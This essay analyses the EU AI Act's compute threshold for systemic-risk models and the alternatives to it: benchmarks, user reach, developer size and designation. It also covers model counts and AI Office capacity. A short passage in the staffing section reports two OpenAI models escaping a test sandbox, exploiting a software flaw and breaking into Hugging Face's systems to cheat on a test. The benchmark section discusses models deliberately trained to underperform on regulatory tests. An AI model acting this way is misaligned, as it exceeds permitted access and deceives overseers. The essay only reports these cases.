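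In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (July 2024), Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued that such thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of the paper's examples was Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that much smaller models, including Meta's Llama 3 8B, outperformed within a year. By the 6 × N × D formula, training Falcon, with 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters and some 15 trillion tokens, took about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as much.

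The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Hooker recommended thresholds that adjust over time and a risk index that combines compute with other measures, rather than abandoning compute altogether. Heim and Koessler also expected regulators to update their thresholds and add other metrics. They differed mainly over how much harm a poor first filter does. If crossing the threshold only means that officials take a closer look, a mistake does little harm. Under the AI Act, however, the provider of a model that crosses it takes on all the extra duties unless it successfully contests the classification. Heim and Koessler thought existing laws largely fitted their recommendations, and the EU's extra duties do consist mostly of evaluating and managing risk. Even so, their defence of compute as a filter supports the duty to notify better than it supports the full set.

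In February 2025, soon after DeepSeek's models drew wide attention, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) listed efficiency gains, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and reinforcement learning as reasons to doubt the compute test. Among the Joint Research Centre's outside experts, Erben and colleagues still considered compute the best measure available before deployment. In the same collection, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren's *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) described benchmarks as potentially more robust than FLOP because benchmark results, unlike a compute total, reflect the quality of the training data.

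Carey thinks a risk-based law should impose duties in proportion to the risk, but the Act divides general-purpose models into those that pose systemic risk and those that do not. This objection also applies to any replacement for the compute threshold. A better measure would misclassify fewer models, but a model just above the threshold would still have far heavier duties than one just below.

### Benchmark scores

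The legislators named benchmarks in Article 51 as a way to judge high-impact capabilities but did not specify which ones to use. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose combining a model's results on several benchmarks into a single score and comparing it with a reference model's score. The enforcement authority would choose the reference model and move the cutoff as the leading models improved. This closely follows the Act's definition, which also compares models with the most advanced ones.

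To show how the method works, they ran 33 models on four benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects
- GPQA-diamond, science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour
- MATH-level-5, the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems
- HumanEval, short programming tasks

They put the results on a common scale and applied principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation among the models. This combination accounted for 69 per cent of the variation, and they interpret it as general capability. To calculate a model's score, they write each result as a fraction between 0 and 1, multiply it by a weight, add the four products and subtract 5.25. The weights are 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval.

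Llama 3.1 405B got 73.2 per cent on MMLU-Pro, 35.9 on GPQA-diamond, 45.2 on MATH-level-5 and 82.9 on HumanEval. Its combined score is therefore 1.90 + 1.17 + 1.04 + 1.64 − 5.25, or about 0.5. For the demonstration, Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model. It scored 0.99, so Llama 3.1 405B would not have counted as having high-impact capabilities. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.83 and would have qualified. According to DeepSeek, that model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

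The compute threshold covers Llama 3.1 405B, which used nearly four times 10^25 FLOP, but not DeepSeek-V3, which used a third of the threshold. Of these two models, the benchmark test covers only DeepSeek-V3. This is a strong argument for benchmarks for anyone who thinks the class should contain the most capable models.

The same demonstration also shows how easily a benchmark test can go wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, scored −2.66, third from last, because it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed with 73.3 per cent on MATH-level-5, slightly above OpenAI's far stronger o1-preview. That figure is almost certainly wrong, and may be one of the estimates that filled gaps in the data. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the exercise a proof of concept with many known failures and say that a real version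 would need much more rigour. A compute estimate can be out by a factor of two, but an error of that size is unlikely to put one of the best models of its day near the bottom of a ranking.

They also tested whether the ranking depended on their choice of benchmarks. Leaving out any one of the four changed the order of only about 4 per cent of model pairs, and leaving out two changed 6 to 10 per cent. The ranking as a whole therefore seems fairly stable, but legal duties would depend on the few models near the cutoff. The November 2024 version of Mistral Large scored 0.94, against 0.99 for GPT-4o. Two more percentage points on GPQA-diamond, or about four of its 198 questions, would have put it above the cutoff. There was less doubt about compute, since LexisNexis reported that Epoch AI counted Mistral Large 2 among the models above 10^25 FLOP.

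Benchmark tests are cheap. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark as too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 or takes one skilled person more than three days to set up and run. They would also stop testing weak models early. In their illustrative figures, a model that scored below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests, and the next stage would require at least 40 per cent on GPQA-diamond and 45 per cent on MATH-level-5.

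The greater drawback is that a provider cannot run benchmarks until a model exists, whereas it can calculate compute before training starts. It could test unfinished versions during training, but the last stages of development can change the results considerably. If benchmarks replaced compute, the AI Office would lose much of the early warning it now gets from notifications.

An authority with access to the model could repeat the tests, which makes the results easier to verify than most company figures. However, a provider could avoid the extra duties by training its model to do badly on the chosen benchmarks or by testing it half-heartedly. Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that low scores would damage the provider's reputation, that statistical analysis or whistleblowers could expose deliberate manipulation, and that if the authority got a much higher score with the same methods, its score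 should prevail. The reputation argument is the weakest, because customers look at the newest tests, and a company could advertise excellent results on those while doing poorly on the older ones that the regulator prescribed.

Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a benchmark when the three best models came within a percentage point of the maximum, and review the whole set every six months. They thought HumanEval might already have reached that stage by May 2025. The other three have almost certainly become much less useful for telling leading models apart since then. If the list were part of a delegated act, the Commission would struggle to replace benchmarks twice a year for the same reason that it would struggle to change the FLOP threshold that often. Using scores as evidence in the capability test would also be legally safer than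 attaching a new presumption to them.

Finally, a high score shows that a model is generally capable, but not that it is dangerous. Vanschoren (2025) examines safety benchmarks in a separate study for the Joint Research Centre, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*.

### Counting users

The legislators gave some weight to a model's reach, meaning how widely people use it. Under *Recital 111*, as published by the European Commission, a model should count as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". Article 3 is narrower, because it ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, and a recital cannot override an article. It is therefore doubtful that a model without those capabilities could be classified as posing systemic risk because of wide use alone.

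Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, argue that wide use can be a risk in itself because it multiplies the effects of a model's biases. A chatbot that tended to argue against AI regulation might persuade only a small share of its users, but if it had tens of millions of users, that could be enough to influence an election or a law. They give similar examples for gender stereotypes, American cultural norms and misinformation about climate change. A model does not need to be advanced to have such effects, which arise from ordinary use rather than misuse. Röttger and colleagues concede that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they think harms of this kind are almost certainly happening already, while experts disagree about how likely catastrophic risks are.

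Under this proposal, reach is the number of people who interact directly with a particular model. People who read an article that a model wrote do not count, since otherwise nearly every internet user would. Companies that offer a model would report three monthly figures for it: registered users of their apps and websites, internet addresses of unregistered users, and customers who connect to the model through an API, an interface for other software. A person would count only after sending more than a set number of requests, to exclude people who tried the model once. The authority would then add up the figures from all companies.

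Suppose a developer reports 3 million registered users, 400,000 addresses and 20,000 API customers for one model. One of those customers is a company whose own app, built on the model, has 2 million users. The developer counts that company as one customer, so the company must report its users separately, which brings the total to 5.42 million. If half a million people use both the developer's chatbot and the company's app, the real number is about 4.9 million. Röttger and colleagues expect such double counting to be negligible, but that seems optimistic for a popular model that people use in one app at work and another at home.

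Only the companies that offer a model can report how many people use it. Downloads and media mentions do not show this, and survey respondents seldom know which version of a model they are using. Röttger and colleagues would require reports from companies with at least a few thousand users, which they expect would include hundreds of companies, and would treat reach as relevant only when a model had millions of users. They leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand such reports. The count would also miss people who run an open model on their own computers. A provider could try to stay below the cutoff by spreading its users over several versions, although the Commission already treats versions from the same large pre-training run as one model.

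No one can count users before release, so reach could not replace compute as an early warning. The extra duties would also only partly address bias. Protecting a model against theft, for example, does not reduce political bias. Röttger and colleagues found that the four main types of systemic risk in the third draft of the code of practice, which sets out how providers can meet their duties, all concerned frontier capabilities. Providers could still include tests for bias in the risk reports that the draft required.

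The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, is better suited to this kind of harm. It places extra duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI had until January 2027 to comply with duties that include assessing risks to elections, fundamental rights and users' mental well-being. The decision concerned ChatGPT as a service and did not classify any of the models behind it under the AI Act.

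The case shows that the Commission can apply a reach threshold, and that the result depends heavily on what the threshold counts. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts the number of ChatGPT's search users at 159.1 million and describes them as only part of its user base. The figure excludes people who use the chatbot without searching. A model built into ten separate apps with 10 million users each would have far more users than the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million, but no single app would reach it. A reach test under the AI Act would add the most in such cases.

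### The size of the developer

Another approach is to regulate the company and pay less attention to individual models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, June 2025). They suggested applying duties to companies that spend very large amounts on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year. They argued partly that the compute used to train a model becomes less informative as developers find other ways to improve performance. They also argued that many risks depend on how a company behaves across all its work, including how well it guards its secrets and how it uses unreleased models.

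SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, combines the two approaches by applying its heaviest duties only to developers that meet both the 10^26 FLOP threshold and the $500 million revenue test. A developer meets the first condition as soon as it starts training a model that large, and its affiliates' revenue counts towards the second. The law does not cover a supermarket chain with revenue of $50 billion and no such model. A start-up that has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP but sold almost nothing has only the lighter duties, even if it has raised $5 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would probably cover the same start-up, because it would have spent well over $1 billion on research.

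Financial figures are attractive measures because a company knows its revenue and spending before it trains its next model, auditors already check its accounts, and neither figure becomes outdated when algorithms improve. But companies can manipulate these figures by moving work to a subsidiary or a partner, which is presumably why California's legislators counted affiliates. Research spending is easier to disguise than revenue, since a company has some freedom to decide what it calls research and which part of its budget it assigns to AI.

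The main weakness is that money is an even less direct measure of danger than compute. A small company that trained an excellent model cheaply would fall below both the compute threshold and a spending threshold. A revenue condition would be more useful to the EU as an addition to the compute threshold, to protect smaller developers. It could exempt a company with modest sales and a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP from the extra duties without changing the compute threshold. But a developer's low revenue doesn't make a dangerous model safer. The Act also attaches duties to providers of particular models, and Parliament and Council would almost certainly have to legislate to add a revenue condition. In California, the state's technology department must recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the definitions in the state's law.

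### A biology model below every line

All these measures would miss some models. One example is ESM3, a family of models from EvolutionaryScale that design and analyse proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that ESM3's providers should have to assess and reduce the risk that someone uses it to develop a biological weapon. They give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the threshold.

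The paper divides a biological attack into seven stages and judges that ESM3 could make four of them easier. It acknowledges that these judgements are subjective and were not tested by experiment. Other researchers it cites think today's biological tools are unlikely to increase the real danger, and an attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and a way to avoid detection. The paper makes a reasonable case for assessing ESM3 but does not show that it is dangerous.

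The compute figure that Qureshi and colleagues attribute to the smallest version almost certainly belongs to the largest, which has 98 billion parameters and would have reached that figure by going through the data a little more than twice. The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, and training it on the 771 billion tokens they report would take only about 6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The largest version is available only through EvolutionaryScale's own interface, with safety filters. Qureshi and colleagues worry most about the smallest version, because anyone can download it, but its training compute is probably less than a thousandth of the systemic-risk threshold.

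No plausible reduction of the threshold would cover a model as small as ESM3. The benchmarks in Hobbhahn and colleagues' set use questions and tasks in human language, which ESM3 cannot process. Its users are mostly specialists, and a company can train such a model for far less than $1 billion a year.

The Act gives some support for designating ESM3, because Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output that the Commission should consider. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, which under its guidelines generate language, and ESM3 generates proteins. By the corrected estimate, the small version of ESM3 also falls short of the guidelines' 10^23 FLOP threshold, although Qureshi and colleagues believed that it was well above it.

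These criteria are only indicative, and the guidelines call for an assessment of each case. Qureshi and colleagues point to recital 98, under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data using self-supervision at scale, should count as general. They consider it unclear whether performing many different tasks within biology is enough. Changing the number in Article 51(2) would not bring ESM3 under the rules for designated models. Qureshi and colleagues think the quickest remedy is for the Commission to read the definition broadly and designate ESM3, preferably while revising its guidelines so that a model can qualify through wide ability within one field. Alternatively, Parliament and the Council could amend the Act to let the Commission designate models that are not general-purpose.

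### Designation in place of a new measure

The Commission may not need a new measure in the law if it can designate any general-purpose model with sufficient capabilities or impact. Annex XIII already lets it consider benchmarks, users and compute together, as Hooker's index would. It can also consider factors that are hard to quantify. In its answers on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, the Commission wrote that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" for designation. The legislators intended designation to complement the threshold, according to the text of recital 111 reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

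This works well for an occasional exception such as DeepSeek-V3, and a new presumption would be excessive if only two or three models a year needed it.

Designation still depends on the Commission knowing which models to examine. Under its current guidance, providers below 10^25 FLOP do not have to come forward, and the AI Office is too small to evaluate every new model. Benchmarks and user numbers would help it choose which to examine, even if they had no legal effect. The Office could run a standard set of tests on each prominent new model and look more closely at any that scored close to the leading models. An error like the one with DeepSeek-R1 would then waste some staff time, but officials would check the result before any provider took on new duties. The Office could also change its tests whenever they became outdated, without a delegated act or an objection period.

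The same approach would work for a model's reach. If the Office learned that a model below the threshold had 30 million users in the EU, it could ask what risks this created and whether the Digital Services Act already dealt with them. It would need the companies' cooperation or a legal basis for requesting user numbers, and that need remains the weak point of Röttger and colleagues' plan.

The Commission does not appear to have announced any designation under the AI Act by early December 2026, so there is no record yet by which to judge whether designation can do this. Article 52, as the AI Act Service Desk reproduces it, requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. No list seems to be available on the Commission's website, so outsiders cannot see which models it includes or whether any of them are below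 10^25 FLOP.

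## Which models the threshold should catch, and how many it catches

Whether 10^25 FLOP is too low depends on which models belong in the systemic-risk class. The threshold could follow the frontier, so that the class always contains the leading models. Or it could mark a fixed level of capability, so that a model in the class stays there however far others advance. Following the frontier has usually meant raising the threshold over time, while holding capability fixed means lowering it.

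### The frontier or a fixed level of capability

OpenAI's GPT-4 was one of the most advanced models in existence in 2023. If the threshold should catch only models at the current frontier, GPT-4 dropped out of that class some time ago. If it should catch every model with at least GPT-4's abilities, the class still includes GPT-4 and many later models, some of which took far less compute to train.

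The definition of high-impact capabilities compares a model with the most advanced models, which is the best evidence that the legislators had the frontier in mind. They gave no date for the comparison, so the natural reading is that officials should use the best models at the time they apply the test. The "state of the art" in Article 51(3) also changes over time. In 2023, the Commission justified the extra duties on the grounds that nobody yet understood these models well enough. That reason weakens as a model ages and researchers learn what it can do.

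The definition of systemic risk gives some support to tying the threshold to a fixed level of capability, because an older model can still cause the harms the definition lists and may have more users than the newest one. The legislators also named algorithmic improvements as a reason to adjust the threshold. A regulator who wanted to keep the threshold at the same capability would have to respond to every such improvement, while one who wanted it to follow the frontier would need to respond only if the leading developers began to use less compute.

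On balance, the frontier reading fits the text better. The Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, so even the list of harms depends on comparison with the most advanced models. But the legislators did not specify how close to the leaders a model must be. Taken strictly, "match or exceed" would cover only a handful of models, fewer than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues recommend. They do not derive that range from the Act, and they write that the right number depends on a market analysis of current frontier companies.

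The two aims lead to very different thresholds. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold set at one tenth of the largest run would be 5 × 10^25. If the compute needed for a given capability halves each year, a threshold tied to the capabilities of 2023 would now be about 1.25 × 10^24, one fortieth of the first. Epoch estimates that frontier training runs have grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continues and the compute needed keeps halving, the ratio between the two thresholds would grow tenfold each year.

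A tenth of the largest known run is also only half of 10^26 FLOP, the figure that both Microsoft and Erben et al. proposed. At the earlier growth rate, the largest run would have passed 10^27 FLOP by now. Either growth in the compute used for the largest runs has slowed or some developers have not disclosed their largest runs.

### Frontier models below 10^26

A recent disclosure complicates the argument that following the frontier means raising the threshold to 10^26. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, announced on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that some took considerably less, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports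 Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the main run.

By the Act's definition, a model that advances the frontier has high-impact capabilities. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would therefore remove the presumption from some models that plainly belong in the class, both from one of the industry's leading companies and from outsiders such as DeepSeek that use unusually little compute. Anthropic has not published which of its models exceed 10^26. A commenter on the LessWrong post guessed that Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, used more than that and that several versions of Opus used less.

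Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's law, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for the models of large developers. That is the same number as the EU's threshold, though McCandlish was not discussing the delegated act. He expected the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do. This makes the recommendation more persuasive than a company's request for lighter duties, although a rule limited to large developers would also avoid setting a precedent for covering Anthropic's smaller competitors.

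McCandlish also said that relying on 10^26 FLOP had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. If so, the OpenAI models involved used less compute than that threshold, but Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot see other developers' training data.

### Epoch AI's counts

No official count is public, so most estimates rely on Epoch AI. Its list of models above the threshold has 33 entries and runs to mid-2025. Epoch names 22 more models that it thinks are below 10^25 but cannot confidently rule out.

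Epoch searched recent releases from the leading companies, the top of benchmark rankings and the most-downloaded large models. Where a developer had published enough information, it calculated training compute from the model's size and data or from the hardware. Otherwise it usually inferred compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

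Epoch gives a numerical estimate of training compute for 25 of the 33 models. The other eight are all from OpenAI or Google, and Epoch includes them because of their performance and the companies' resources. The table shows how many of those 25 models would exceed each of several possible thresholds.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Models above it | Developers | European developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 25 | 12 | Mistral AI |
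| 2 × 10^25 | 16 | 8 | Mistral AI |
| 4 × 10^25 | 6 | 5 | none |
| 10^26 | 2 | 2 | none |

The top row includes two models from the American company Inflection that Epoch puts at exactly 10^25. Nine of the 25 estimates are below 2 × 10^25, close enough to the threshold that an ordinary error could put the model on the other side. The two models above 10^26 are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch calls the Claude Opus 4 figure speculative and thinks the true one is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. Epoch also puts Grok 4, which is not on the list, above 10^26, making at least three models above that level.

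Legal duties could apply to fewer than 33 models. Epoch's list includes Chinese models that may not be available in the EU and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. It also includes three video generators (OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3), and Kumar and Manning (2025) write in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that it is unclear whether such models count as general-purpose. Epoch lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 separately, although it thinks OpenAI probably built them on a model like GPT-4o. If the two share a large pre-training run, the Commission would treat them as one model.

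But companies also train models that they never release. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may apply to these too, and no public count can include them.

### Why published counts differ

According to Kumar and Manning, Epoch had already counted 30 models above the threshold in April 2025. A technology website reported in May 2026 that the number had jumped from 12 to more than 30 in under two weeks (Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026* (2026)), but this almost certainly did not happen. The figure of 12 probably came from a narrower selection, such as the models Epoch calls notable.

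Epoch AI calls a model notable if it advanced the state of the art, gathered more than 1,000 citations, had over a million monthly users, cost over a million dollars to develop, or was historically significant. At lower levels of compute, counting only notable models gives a much smaller number. In May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable. Epoch's "frontier" label is narrower still and covers only models that were among the five largest by training compute when they came out. Comparing a count of one kind with a later count of another can suggest growth that did not occur.

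The same website, Tech Jack Solutions, reported that frontier training compute was growing 44-fold a year, while Epoch estimated about fivefold. Its follow-up article, *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026), attributed the count of more than 30 models to another outlet and acknowledged that it could not confirm how quickly the count had changed.

### Forecasts and what happened

Erben and colleagues forecast the number of models above 10^25 FLOP for August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Their forecasts ranged from 25 to 2,007 models, presumably for the earliest and latest of those dates. They argued that regulators might run short of capacity, citing aggressive projections of hundreds of models by 2026.

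Epoch counted 33 models above the threshold in mid-2025, or 55 including uncertain ones, which was near the bottom of the forecast range. Reaching 2,007 by August 2026 would have required developers to release about 150 such models a month. In April 2026 Bertuzzi still expected only tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. The upper part of the forecast was therefore far too high, and the range was too wide to be much use in deciding how many staff to hire.

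Kumar and Manning produced a narrower forecast in April 2025. They expected the total compute used by AI developers to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40 per cent of it would go into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the following two years. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90 per cent of training compute. They ran the calculation 1,000 times, varying uncertain inputs such as the largest run's share of the total.

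The table shows their median forecasts, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets. The middle columns are running totals, and the last column covers only models released that year.

| Year | Above 10^25 by year's end | Above 10^26 by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
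| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The forecast for 10^25 looks reasonable so far. Epoch's count in mid-2025 falls between Kumar and Manning's median forecasts of 23 models for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025. Kumar and Manning's own checks are weaker evidence, because they mostly tested the method on the same years their inputs came from.

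The forecast for 10^26 may be too high. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly forecast about 30 notable models by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. But both forecasts extrapolate from the same Epoch database, so their agreement adds little evidence. If a company as prominent as Anthropic has kept most of its 2026 models below 10^26, the conservative scenario looks more likely than it did.

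A single increase to 10^26 would hold down the number of models caught for a few years at most. In Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, as many models exceed 10^26 at the end of 2028 as exceed 10^25 at the end of 2026. Epoch projects more than 200 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2030.

A relative threshold of one tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would catch 14 to 16 new models a year, within the target of 10 to 20. The count is steady partly because the method assumes that developers will keep dividing compute among large and small models much as they did before. The 90 per cent interval for 2026 is 6 to 29 models. Some of the previous year's models would also stay above the threshold until the largest run grew enough to exclude them, so the total at any one time would be somewhat higher than the yearly figure.

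### Which companies would leave at 10^26

The threshold affects fewer companies than models. The 33 models on Epoch's list come from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made more than half of the models. Seven of the developers are American, three are Chinese, one is Saudi (the oil company Aramco) and one is European (Mistral AI).

If the threshold had been 10^26 FLOP when Epoch compiled the list, eight of the 12 companies would have had no model above it: Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia and Zhipu. Anthropic and xAI would still have had at least one. OpenAI and Google might have too, depending on how much compute was used to train their eight models without estimates.

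A company whose models all fall below the threshold saves a lot, because it no longer needs the staff and procedures for the extra duties. Anthropic would have saved less. Four of its five models on the list would have fallen below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but it would have had to keep its risk management in place for the fifth.

Mistral is the clearest European beneficiary of a higher threshold, which helps to explain the French government's interest. Epoch estimates 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large and 2.1 × 10^25 for Mistral Large 2. It based the first estimate on the known training cost and a cloud provider's prices. It labels both estimates as low-precision, so Mistral Large may never have been above the current threshold. Because Mistral has until August 2027 to bring these older models into compliance, a higher threshold would matter more for its newer and future ones. If Mistral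 has since trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, the company would remain in the class anyway.

On Epoch's estimates, a threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have been enough to release the two Mistral models on the list, and it would have kept the presumption in place for more frontier models than a threshold of 10^26. A general increase is also poorly targeted as industrial policy, since seven of the eight companies that would have left the list are not European.

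Other European developers would gain mainly by being able to use more training compute without triggering the presumption. The Commission put the cost of a 10^25 run at tens of millions of euros, so at the same price per operation a 10^26 run would cost hundreds of millions. A European start-up could spend €100 million on training and stay below the higher threshold.

The change would affect few European companies that adapt other developers' models. Under the one-third rule for modified models, a company that modifies Llama 3.1 405B generally becomes a provider only if it uses more than about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to do so, and most businesses that fine-tune a model use far less.

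### What the AI Office can supervise

Stan reported in July 2026 that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, roughly one for each model on Epoch's list. If the total reached Kumar and Manning's median of 77 by the end of 2026, the same staff would provide about one person for every two models. For a class of 15 models, they would provide more than two people per model.

Supervising a model takes several steps. Erben and colleagues propose that the provider notify the Office three times: when it commits the compute, when training ends, and when the model is final. The Office would check the declared compute by comparing an estimate based on the hardware with one based on the model's size and data. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Office can also evaluate models before release. Preparing the equipment and experts for an evaluation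 could take weeks. Staff would then have to read the provider's risk assessment and follow up any serious incidents.

Investigating a single incident could occupy much of the unit. OpenAI confirmed, for example, that two of its models had escaped a secure test environment, used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and broken into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on a test. To establish how this happened, officials would need access to the models, records from OpenAI and Hugging Face, and people who could interpret them.

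The Commission has not published how much staff time it spends on each model. If a thorough evaluation took four people three months, the unit's 36 staff could evaluate 36 models a year working on evaluations full time, or 18 working on them half time. Kumar and Manning's medians imply about 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026, and 17 above 10^26. At half time, the staff could evaluate all the new models above 10^26 but not all those above 10^25. If an evaluation took six weeks instead of three months, they could evaluate all 32 at half time.

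Limited staff is a weaker argument for a higher threshold than it seems, because the extra duties fall on providers, who must assess their own models whether or not the Office tests them. The Office can examine the strongest models thoroughly and read only the paperwork for the rest, just as tax authorities audit only a fraction of returns. Classifying many models would be a problem for the Office mainly if many providers contested their classification.

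### Evidence on whether the class is too large

The Commission could use information it already has or can demand to settle much of the dispute over how many models the threshold catches. It should know from providers' notifications how many separate models and companies are in the class. It could publish how many models lie between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, between 3 × 10^25 and 10^26, and above 10^26, without revealing any company's exact compute figure.

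The models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP matter most, and the Commission would need to know how capable they are. Suppose there were 40, and 35 were well behind the leading models on current tests. The class would then be too large by the Act's own definition, and raising the threshold would be sensible. But if 15 of them were as strong as the Claude models McCandlish described, raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove from the class many of the models the legislators most wanted to cover.

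Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator should raise a threshold if evaluations consistently find minimal risk in the models above it. The Office could apply this by testing a sample of models just above 10^25 FLOP for dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. If the tests found little, that would support raising the threshold, provided they were demanding enough to reveal these abilities in stronger models.

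Someone who wants the class to cover a fixed level of danger need not object to a threshold just because it catches many models. If 100 models could each help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack, that would be a reason to give the AI Office more staff. Removing 80 of them from the presumption would only make the workload look smaller.

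## How algorithmic efficiency changes what 10^25 FLOP buys

Better algorithms let developers get more out of 10^25 FLOP than they could when the negotiators chose that number, and more efficient hardware lets them pay less for it. Article 51(3) names both as grounds for a new threshold. How far each would move the threshold depends on how quickly it has improved.

### Cheaper computation

On the hardware side, the compute that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). At that rate it grows about 3.4-fold (1.5^3) in three years, so a 10^25 FLOP training run that cost €50 million at the end of 2023 would cost about €15 million at the end of 2026. To keep covering only developers who can spend €50 million on a run, the Commission would have to raise the threshold to about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

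The largest training runs have grown much faster than that, mostly because companies spend more. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that spending grows about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.5-fold annual growth in compute per dollar gives nearly the fourfold annual growth in the largest runs. Erben and colleagues also found that buying more chips has recently contributed more than buying better ones.

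This matters legally because Article 51(3) mentions hardware efficiency but not budgets. Its examples are not exhaustive, so the Commission could argue that larger budgets have changed the state of the art too. But if it relied on hardware efficiency alone, it could not justify a threshold of 10^26 FLOP until about 2029.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

Suppose a developer needed 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain test score in 2023, and a new method reaches it with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a fourfold efficiency gain. A developer who applies the new method and still uses 10^25 FLOP gets a model that would previously have required 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which researchers call the model's effective compute. "Algorithmic progress" is an imprecise term for such gains because most estimates include the effect of better training data.

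The simplest way to estimate the rate is to pick a score, find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and draw a line through them. Usually only a handful of models qualify, and many developers do not publish their training compute. Researchers can instead fit a statistical formula to hundreds of models, but the estimate depends on the formula. Or they can train models with old and new methods and compare the results, which is so expensive that they have done it only with very small models.

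The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who used the statistical approach on 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and started from a known scaling law:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N its number of parameters and D its number of training tokens. E is the error that no amount of training removes, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. To represent progress, N and D are replaced with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially over time, so that a parameter or token in a 2023 model counts as several in a 2015 model.

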